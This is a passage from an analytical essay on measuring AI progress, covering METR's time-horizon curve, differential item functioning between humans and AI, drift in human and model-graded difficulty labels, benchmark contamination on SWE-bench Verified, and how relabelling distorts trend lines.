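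MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, has no exact timings to check the estimates against, but their order is sensible. Submitting a valid entry is estimated to take less time than beating the median competitor, and most estimates for winning a medal are between four and 64 hours. The results for GDPval are harder to believe. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations designed its tasks to resemble their real work, yet the most common estimates are four to 15 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the models had succeeded, without an expert's answer for comparison, and a lenient judge would make the tasks look easy and therefore quick. No model in the data attempted both GDPval and METR's tasks, so the two can be linked only through other benchmarks.

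Liu and colleagues used the same line to convert models' abilities into time horizons. These doubled about every six months, close to METR's original finding, but the horizons for individual models can differ a lot from METR's. Liu and colleagues estimated roughly two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in their data. METR measured four hours and 49 minutes, though with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Liu and colleagues had results for this model only from SWE-bench Verified.

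### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

A straight line can fit well overall and still miss a bend. Nguyen and Fithian looked for one in METR's newer suite, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They replaced this with a flexible function, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the AI system's ability, t is the task's human time, and β is a slope that all the systems share. The shape of f is fitted to the data, with the constraint that f can't fall as tasks get longer. METR had already tried flexible curves without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate curve for each AI system. A single curve shared by 26 systems can be fitted to far more data.

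The resulting curve is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On METR's suite, a task that takes people half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes them a few minutes.

As a result, two tenfold increases in the time horizon can require very different improvements in an AI system's odds of success. Suppose that β is 1, and that difficulty rises by 0.3 units from three-minute to 30-minute tasks and by 3 units from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A system with a three-minute horizon would already succeed on 43% of 30-minute tasks, and its odds of success on them would only have to rise by 35% for it to reach a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on just 5% of five-hour tasks, and its odds would have to rise twentyfold for it to reach a five-hour horizon.

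The flat stretch may be partly due to faulty labels. On METR's short tasks, people spent much of their time reading instructions and submitting answers, so times in this range may be a poor measure of the work's difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. They fitted two versions, a simple one and a fuller one that also lets each task be harder or easier than the average for its length. Both did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the bend matters more for reading the middle of METR's chart than for reading its newest points.

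### Predictiveness and comparability

The bend illustrates two separate requirements for a human-time label. The first, which Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness, is that human time should help predict which tasks an AI system will solve. If it doesn't, one system can have a much longer horizon than another but be only slightly more likely to succeed at any given task.

One analysis tests whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI by plotting each task's computed difficulty against the logarithm of its human time. It compares the results with a line on which difficulty rises by about 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time, meaning that human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite does well by this standard overall, but badly for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

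The other requirement is comparability, meaning that equal distances on the chart should represent about equal increases in difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30, for example, should add about as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian plot the predicted success rate on tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the AI systems' release dates. Wide gaps between the curves mean that human time is predictive, but if the gaps are uneven, equal steps in time are not comparable. The curves for four-minute and 15-minute tasks are unusually close together.

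These checks don't test whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number is enough to describe an AI system's ability, or whether the human times are measured well. Nguyen and Fithian assume all three, so a suite could pass both checks and still contain tasks that nobody cares about.

Despite the bend, their ability scores reproduce METR's chart almost perfectly. After they stretched and shifted the scores to fit METR's scale, the R² with the logarithm of METR's horizons was 0.996, and the match was visibly closer than for their own corrected horizons. The formulas help explain this. If difficulty is a straight line in log time, then:

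log horizon = α / β

With a curve, one more step is necessary to turn ability back into time:

log horizon = f⁻¹(α / β)

Here f⁻¹ converts a difficulty into the corresponding log human time. METR's method leaves out this conversion, so its results stay close to plain ability scores. Each system's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so a bend in f over one short range hardly affects it.

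METR's chart therefore shows well how ability on its tasks has grown, even where its vertical axis is a poor guide to how many minutes of work an AI system can do. The match is partly luck, because it would not have held if the curve had been more crooked. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the line to stay straight for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

### Equal human time, unequal difficulty

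Even where difficulty rises steadily with human time, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all tasks of the same length were equally hard, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. An AI system usually either succeeds at a task consistently or fails at it consistently, and METR's curve declines gradually largely because it combines tasks of both kinds.

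Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, measured this variation with a model in which tasks can be harder or easier than average for their length. Moss expresses the difference as time, so that a one-hour task, for example, might be as hard for AI as an average five-hour task. Moss found that a sizeable share of METR's tasks are as hard as average tasks 22 times as long.

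The variation matters most for the 80% horizon. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, but half of the tasks of that length are two units easier and half are two units harder. Its chances on these are 97% and 35%, which average 66%. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because an 80% chance can rise by at most 20 percentage points. If the system starts with a 50% chance instead, its chances are 88% and 12%, which still average 50%.

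Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten, because METR had in effect considered only tasks of average difficulty.

METR researchers disputed this in the comments, pointing out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length together, so the curve already reflects the hard ones. Moss conceded that the description of METR's method had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI systems. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If so, the tasks still vary in difficulty, but less than Moss found,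 and more accurate human times would show how much they vary.

### Where the link is weak

In its 2025 comparison of different fields, METR excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if the time a task takes people was too poor a guide to whether models would fail at it. A benchmark was excluded if, for more than half of the models, doubling that time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own suite, doubling the time raises the odds by about 80%.

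Questions about long videos are the clearest case where a task that takes people longer is not much harder for AI. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, a video would have to last more than 1,000 minutes before the model failed half the time. To check whether this was because long videos contain more irrelevant footage, METR tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed for the answer. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data are consistent with no fall at all.

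But someone who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer in a few minutes, so a video's length isn't the same as human time. METR couldn't find timings of people answering such questions. The result is a good argument against labelling tasks by video length, but it doesn't show whether actual human times would work.

A job's price can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each labelled with the amount paid for it. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, yet OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR found this surprising because the work resembles that in other software benchmarks. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the reason was still unknown. One possible reason is that clients also pay for urgency or importance, which don't make a bug harder to fix.

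Human time can also predict difficulty for AI within a field but not between fields. In early 2025, the best agents' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for software and reasoning. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, though most people click accurately without trouble. An hour-long computer-use task and an hour-long programming task would have had the same label at that time, even though the computer-use task was much harder for AI.

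*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. It tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks, selected from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. People with relevant work experience reported how long each task takes and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

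When a task took people ten times as long, the AI's odds of success were only 24% lower, which is a surprisingly small difference. From a success rate of 60%, it is a drop of 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data that the odds fall by 66% for the same increase in time. METR's separate curves for each model are steeper and imply a fall of 84% to 90%. The table shows some of the differences between types of job.

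| Type of job | Success rate | Average human time | Change in odds of success when a task takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −32% |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −25% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −13% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −6% (could be chance) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +7% (could be chance) |

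The data show no clear relation between human time and AI success in about half of the job types. Even for computer and mathematical work, the relation is much weaker than on METR's suite, so the subject of the tasks can't fully explain the difference.

Mertens and colleagues considered whether bad time estimates could explain the difference, since random errors in the labels flatten the curve. The typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, but it is about a factor of two in METR's own estimates, by Barry's figures. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data didn't explain the difference either. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and their own are more open-ended.

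The test format probably contributed as well. A single prompt had to contain everything needed for each task, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. A job that takes someone a week usually involves finding information, working with files and talking to colleagues. Reducing it to one prompt removes much of this, which may make long tasks easier for AI without changing short ones much. The study is therefore strong evidence against applying METR's curve to written answers in other jobs, but weaker evidence about agents that have to do the whole job.

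On these tasks, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, while the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rose by about eight to ten percentage points a year. The success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in it produces a large increase in the horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer the success rate as a measure of progress.

### Differential item functioning

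In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to Janice Scheuneman's 1979 definition of an unbiased item, on which people of equal ability have the same chance of a correct answer regardless of their group. A difference in success rates alone isn't DIF, because one group may be better at the subject.

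To test for DIF with the Rasch model, researchers calculate the items' difficulties separately for each group, put both sets on a common scale and compare them. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* did this for men and other students and found no significant difference for any item.

The same calculation could compare people with AI agents. Suppose tasks A, B and C have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people, and 1, −1 and 0 for agents, so that each set averages zero. Task A is two units harder for agents than for people. A person with an ability of zero would solve it 73% of the time, and an agent with the same ability would solve it 27% of the time. A chart that used the human difficulties would show A as the easiest task, although it is the hardest for agents.

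This method detects only differences in how hard tasks are for agents relative to the other tasks. If all three tasks were two units harder for agents, the agents would get a lower ability estimate and no task would show DIF. Researchers usually estimate ability from the same test they are checking for DIF, so they can't tell from the results alone whether the whole test favours people.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, applies differential item functioning (DIF) to humans and chatbots so that teachers can adapt exams to the existence of chatbots. Simpler comparisons also suggest that some questions are unusually hard for one group. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested AI models on 21 physics questions that 267 first-year students had answered.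 On five of the questions, the models differed especially sharply from the students and from each other. The comparison used success rates without adjusting for ability, so it is only weak evidence of DIF.

Agent tasks are harder to test this way because few people attempt each one, typically about four in METR's suite. Those attempts are enough to estimate roughly how long people take, but far too few to build a separate scale of human difficulty. Researchers can instead look for tasks that are much harder or easier for AI than their human times predict, as Moss did. Such a task may have DIF, or its human time may be inaccurate.

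DIF between AI models would be a problem for computed difficulties too, because the difficulties would depend on which models supplied the results. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that language models have many different architectures, so the same question might not test the same thing in all of them.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such differences between five model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five question-answering benchmarks. After accounting for differences in many kinds of ability, they estimated how much each question still favoured one family over another (its differential item functioning, or DIF). They divided the models into two groups by the account that had uploaded them, and the questions with the most DIF in one group tended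 to have it in the other. The differences were therefore not just chance, but they found no type of content that explained them.

To see whether this affects rankings, Zheng and Yang used one group of models to choose the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the original mix of topics and difficulty. They then ranked the other group of models on that half. The overall rankings changed little. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families swapped places if their original scores were within one percentage point. With random halves of the questions, about 11% to 25% of these pairs did. On the fifth benchmark, choosing questions by DIF made no more difference than choosing at random.

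Zheng and Yang found no general bias towards any one family, because no family benefited on every benchmark. The benchmarks used single questions, and agent tasks might have more or less DIF. The results suggest that DIF is unlikely to hide a large improvement on a chart of AI progress, but could easily determine which of two similar models ranks first.

A time horizon may be more vulnerable, because a few tasks can have a large effect on it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time. A company could raise its model's horizon by training the model on machine learning and cybersecurity, the subjects of many of those tasks.

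Such an effect is hard to recognise. For example, on four public RE-Bench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. These problems, which involve making something run faster or score higher, largely explain why Opus 4.6's horizon is so much longer on the full suite than on METR's private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally very good at optimisation. This skill could be a special strength, which would count as DIF, or part of a general improvement. To tell which, evaluators would need results on the same problems from other models of similar overall ability.

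## Do the labels move as models improve?

Even a label that suits today's agents can mislead if the same task would get a different label next year. There are good reasons to expect labels to stay the same. If an engineer took four hours on a task in 2024, that remains true however good agents become. OpenAI's raters labelled SWE-bench Verified in a single campaign, so the time bands have been the same for every model since. Evaluators can also keep a model grader's version and instructions fixed, and rerun it on any label they doubt.

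This works for a closed set of old tasks. But evaluators need new tasks when a suite becomes too easy for agents, and the people or models that label them may have changed since the last round. Evaluators also revise old labels, as METR did in January 2026 when it updated the human times of 26 tasks. METR didn't say in its announcement whether the new times were longer or shorter, but it published the data for both versions, so anyone can check. Unintended drift is harder to spot, and the evidence for it is much better for some kinds of label than for others.

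### Raters whose standard shifts

People can change their idea of a category without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue side of the range. For the other, the blue share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots and stayed at 6% for the last 650. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had rejected at the start, while the first group's judgements hadn't changed.

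The effect still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer. In a separate study with 91 students, they asked some to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five who did so best. The payment seems to have weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and students called fewer borderline dots blue.

The last of the seven studies is the most similar to rating how difficult tasks are. Participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided, as an ethics board would, which to allow. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

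If people who rate agent tasks behave the same way, the direction of the drift depends on what they mean by "hard". Some may mean hard for current AI. Such tasks become rarer as agents improve, so these raters would start calling easier tasks hard, and the success rate in the hard tier would rise faster than agents actually improve. Others may mean tasks that would take a person a lot of effort. These become more common as users delegate longer work, so these raters would reserve the label for tasks that need even more effort, and the chart would understate progress.

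There are also reasons to expect less drift than in the experiments. The students had no reference examples, whereas OpenAI's raters had a written example for each time band. The length of an hour also doesn't depend on the set of tasks, so "one to four hours" should be more stable than "hard". In addition, the dots that changed category were mainly those in the middle of the range, which suggests that raters would mostly move tasks near the boundary between two tiers. The effect can also reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target.

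Exam marking is a closer comparison, since markers apply a written scale to many pieces of work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lists drift among the extensively documented faults of human essay markers, but gives no figures for how far their standards move over a marking period. It does show that trained markers can agree closely, since two markers' average scores differed by 1% of the scale or less on four sets of English essays. Both markers could still have drifted together, which would matter most for a chart. Drift among expert raters of agent tasks is plausible, but the research on dots and essays doesn't measure it.

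### Graders that change version

The evidence about model graders is more direct. Sunkavalli had 12 language models mark the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version.

| Older grader | Newer grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
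| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance, and they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams, its pupils' scores would have fallen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their essays were just as good.

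A correlation wouldn't have revealed this. All 12 graders' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet the harshest grader's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Anthropic's comparison of different wordings for Claude's time estimates has the same limitation, because the correlation would have been just as high if one wording had doubled every estimate.

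*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three models that graded machine learning research proposals, to test the common belief that newer graders are harsher. The newer Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was harsher on 48 test proposals, but the difference on a larger set could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. A difficulty grader that failed this way would put nearly every task in the same tier.

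If a new grader rates every task higher by the same amount, evaluators can subtract the difference. If it ranks the tasks in a different order, no formula can turn the old labels into the new ones, so evaluators have to relabel the old tasks. If it gives almost every task the same score, they shouldn't use it.

Greater knowledge seems to explain little of the difference between newer and older graders' scores. When Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely narrowed. The newer versions were much better at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones, so evaluators have a good reason to upgrade, even though upgrading can change the scale.

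Some upgrades make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared how successive releases of the MiniMax model graded fixed sets of answers. None of the updates changed accuracy significantly, and the largest difference when choosing the better of two answers was 2.2 percentage points. This is only moderate evidence that the releases would assign the same labels, because two graders can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individual cases.

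### Can evaluators freeze a grader?

Labels can change even when the model stays the same. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini and Claude to label whether answers endorsed a stereotype, then repeated the labelling on 150 of those answers a day later. Gemini had first labelled 75 of the 150 as endorsements. The second time, it moved 24 of those to other categories and added none. Claude's decisions about endorsement matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time. The evaluators' own instructions hadn't changed, but the program that sent requests to Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens (small pieces of text) before each request. Ferrara thinks this probably caused the change in Gemini's labels.

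Even a frozen set-up can give different results for the same item when it is run again. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. Running the default set-up again changed the result on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point. If difficulty labels behaved like this, each tier would keep roughly the same share of tasks while many individual tasks moved between tiers. This noise would affect a trend less than drift, which moves labels in one direction.

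Changing the instructions had a larger effect. One of Yorke's alternatives asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other instructions. With it, the share of prompts whose results changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than with a simple rerun, and the overall score fell by about four points. *Who Drifted* (2026) creates grader drift on purpose with a stricter prompt, which tells the grader to choose the lower of two adjacent scores whenever it can't decide. A similar sentence in a difficulty rubric could move many borderline tasks down a tier.

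A frozen grader is also usable only while its provider keeps it available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it marked the English ones. Open-weight models avoid this problem because evaluators can keep their own copies.

None of these studies of grader changes tested difficulty labels. They show that a new version or prompt can change a model's judgements of identical material, which is a good reason to suspect that difficulty labels can change too, but they don't show how much or in which direction. A newer grader might rate tasks as easier because its training data describes AI completing similar work quickly, or as harder because it detects complications that an older grader missed. Evaluators could find out by having both versions label the same few hundred requests. Otherwise, readers of a chart like Anthropic's can't rule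 out that a change of grader caused part of the trend.

### Timing people who use AI every day

METR's label is the time a skilled person needs without AI, and fewer skilled people now want to work that way. METR (2026) encountered this problem while studying how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. In the first round in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second round in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it considered the new data unreliable for measuring AI's effect.

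More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

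In the second round, METR estimated an 18% reduction in time for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

This study is indirect evidence about difficulty labels, because it measured the effect of AI on speed and the developers chose their own tasks. METR assigns the tasks when it times contractors for its task suite, so they can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI, but they can still decline the job or give up partway through. Developers in the study also found it hard to record their time while several agents were running, but that wouldn't distort timings of work done without AI.

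The labels could drift in either direction. Programmers who are out of practice at working without AI might take longer, which would lengthen the labels on newly timed tasks and make agents' horizons look longer. If only people who have kept up their skills still volunteer, the timings might change little or get shorter. Secret use of AI would also shorten them. These effects are plausible, but METR's study didn't measure any of them.

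Old timings aren't affected, but repeating them as a check becomes harder, since by 2027 it may be difficult to find someone comparable to the person timed in 2024. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could persuade more people to work without AI for a few days.

Letting people use AI while they are being timed would make recruitment easier, but the labels would then depend on how good the AI tools were. The developer's 20-hour issue would become a two-hour one, and its label would shrink again whenever the tools improved. An agent could therefore get much better without its time horizon growing.

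Evaluators can also rely more on estimates, as METR already does for most of its longest tasks. These estimates depend on researchers' sense of how long work takes without AI, which may weaken as they use AI every day. The resulting labels could therefore drift, as expert ratings could.

### Tasks that change under a fixed label

A label can also go out of date because the task has changed. Some of METR's tasks depend on websites, and a redesign can make a task easier or harder than it was when METR timed people on it. Evaluators can avoid this by giving agents a saved copy of the site.

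Public tasks can also become easier for later models, because a task and its solution can end up in training data once they are online. A person who has never seen the task still needs as long as before, so the human time is still correct, but it overstates how hard the task was for a model trained on it. This is an example of item parameter drift, the testing profession's term for a change over time in an item's measured difficulty relative to other items.

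OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly and the other 418 tasks were sound, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%.

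Some models did already know details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

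This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while it questioned the models and might have given too much of it away, although OpenAI checked the clearest cases for this. The audit also focused on tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Large differences between scores on SWE-bench Verified could still be informative, because flawed tests hold back every model. Differences near the top are less informative, because a model can gain several points there by remembering what the tests require. OpenAI recommends using SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the tasks.

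The time bands stayed the same throughout. OpenAI's raters could assume that somebody had clarified a vague description, so a task could be labelled as taking under 15 minutes even though an agent with only the original description had almost no chance of solving it. The same task became easy once a model had memorized the fix. Neither change in difficulty was related to how long the work takes a person.

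If a task became familiar to newer models, they would solve it more often than their results on other tasks predicted, and difficulty computed from results would reflect this. But if evaluators add the new results to the old ones and recalculate, they get one difficulty for the whole period. A task that was hard in 2024 and is familiar in 2026 then looks moderately difficult in both years. To see the drift, evaluators need to calculate difficulty separately for older and newer models.

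Companies can also make a suite easier for their models without training on its tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies have their own reasons to train models on the subjects that METR's suite covers. Their models may therefore improve faster on the suite than on other work of the same length, even if nobody is trying to raise the score. Keeping the tasks private prevents models from memorising the answers, but companies can still train on the same kind of work.

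## What moving labels do to a trend line

Label drift can distort a chart of success by tier more than a chart of time horizons. On a tier chart, relabelling can create a rise when the agent hasn't changed, or hide a real one. On a time-horizon chart, many label errors don't affect the growth rate, but errors that depend on a task's length or the year it was labelled do.

### When two tiers improve and the agent doesn't

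Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks, 100 in each of three tiers. It solves 90% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones. Within the medium tier, it solves 70% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half. Six months later, the evaluators' standard for "hard" has loosened, and they now label the 50 harder medium tasks as hard. They run the same agent on the same 300 tasks again.

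| Tier | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% of 100 tasks | 90% of 100 tasks |
| Medium | 60% of 100 tasks | 70% of 50 tasks |
| Hard | 20% of 100 tasks | 30% of 150 tasks |
| All tasks | 56.7% of 300 tasks | 56.7% of 300 tasks |

The medium and hard lines have each risen by ten percentage points, although the agent solved 170 tasks both times. Its success rate on the 50 relabelled tasks was 50%, which is below the old medium average and above the old hard average. Moving them from medium to hard therefore raises both averages. Moving any group of tasks with a success rate between the two averages has the same effect. Raters whose standard drifts mostly move borderline tasks, which are the most likely to fall between the averages.

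Relabelling in the other direction hides progress. Suppose the chart begins with the new labels, with medium at 70% and hard at 30%. The raters then become more reluctant to call anything hard, and the 50 tasks go back to medium. Meanwhile, a better agent arrives and scores ten points higher on every group: 80% on the easier medium tasks, 60% on the 50 that moved and 30% on the original hard tasks. Both lines stay flat, because the medium tier is now the average of 80% and 60%, which is 70%, and the hard tier is still at 30%.

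The overall success rate would have shown the improvement, because it doesn't depend on the labels. If the new agent still solves 90% of the easy tasks, it solves 63.3% of the whole set, up from 56.7%.

### Stage migration in cancer

Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers effect, after a joke attributed to the American humorist. In a BMJ blog post's version, people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

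The best-known real case comes from cancer staging, which sorts patients by how far their disease has spread. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and within each of the three main stages. These gains could easily be mistaken for the effect of better treatment.

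But the later patients had also undergone many new kinds of imaging. The scans revealed metastases, tumours that had spread elsewhere, which earlier doctors would have missed because they caused no symptoms. Doctors therefore put many patients in a "bad" stage who would previously have been put in a "good" one. These patients did worse than the others in the good stage but better than the others in the bad one, so survival rose in each stage without any patient living longer. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted the earlier and later patients by symptoms, which the new scanners couldn't affect, survival was similar. Blesch (2014), in the *Encyclopedia of Biostatistics*, concludes that comparisons of survival need comparable methods of staging.

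The overall rate wasn't a reliable check in this case. Survival rose for the later group as a whole, which moving patients between stages can't cause. Feinstein and colleagues found that this group also had a favourable "zero-time shift", meaning roughly that survival was counted from a point in the illness when the outlook was better. A chart built on everyday use of AI has the same weakness, because its overall success rate can rise when people hand over easier work. If the set of tasks is fixed, success rates that rise within tiers while the overall rate stays flat point clearly to relabelling, but the overall rate is much harder to interpret when the tasks can change.

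### Label error and doubling time

A time horizon doesn't depend on boundaries between tiers, so no task can flatter two averages by crossing one. Wrong labels stretch or squeeze the chart's vertical axis instead. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that a task with a true human time of t gets the label

L = k × t^γ

The factor k multiplies every label by the same amount. If k is 2 and γ is 1, every label is twice as long as it should be. An exponent γ other than 1 makes the error depend on task length. When γ is below 1, labels become shorter relative to the true times as tasks get longer, and when it is above 1 they become longer. For example, if k is 1, γ is 0.9 and times are in minutes, a ten-minute task is labelled as about eight minutes and a ten-hour task as about five and a quarter hours.

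Suppose an AI system's true horizon is H. Tasks of that length carry the label k × H^γ, so that is the horizon the evaluators will measure. In logarithms to base 2, where an increase of 1 is a doubling:

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ k + γ × log₂ H

If the true horizon doubles every D days, log₂ H rises by 1/D each day and the measured version rises by γ/D. The term with k never changes, so it has no effect on the slope:

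measured doubling time = D / γ

A true doubling time of 131 days would look like 146 days if γ were 0.9, and like 119 days if γ were 1.1.

The factor k still shifts the estimated date at which AI systems will reach a particular horizon, by D × log₂ k days. With a doubling time of 131 days, labels that are all twice too long make every milestone appear 131 days too early. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss similarly argues that the supposed tenfold error in METR's 80% horizons would shift forecasts by only about a year if it applied to every model.

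Drift over the calendar works differently. Suppose evaluators score each model on the suite of its day and never go back, and that each year's labellers give the same task a label 25% longer than the year before. The measured horizon then grows for two reasons, and the rates add up:

1 / measured doubling time = 1 / D + log₂(1.25) / 365

A true doubling time of 131 days is 2.79 doublings a year. Growth in the labels adds another 0.32, so the measured rate is 3.11 doublings a year, or one every 117 days. If the labels shrank by 20% a year instead, the measured doubling time would be 148 days.

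These distortions are modest because AI systems have improved so quickly. For label inflation alone to produce a 131-day doubling time, the label on the same task would have to grow about sevenfold each year. Kinniment and colleagues give the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. Even if that figure included label inflation of 25% a year, the true doubling time would be about four months.

Evaluators can remove calendar drift by scoring old and new models on the same suite, which turns the drift into an error in k shared by all the models. But they can't always rerun the old models. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had them. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold.

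### The January 2026 revision

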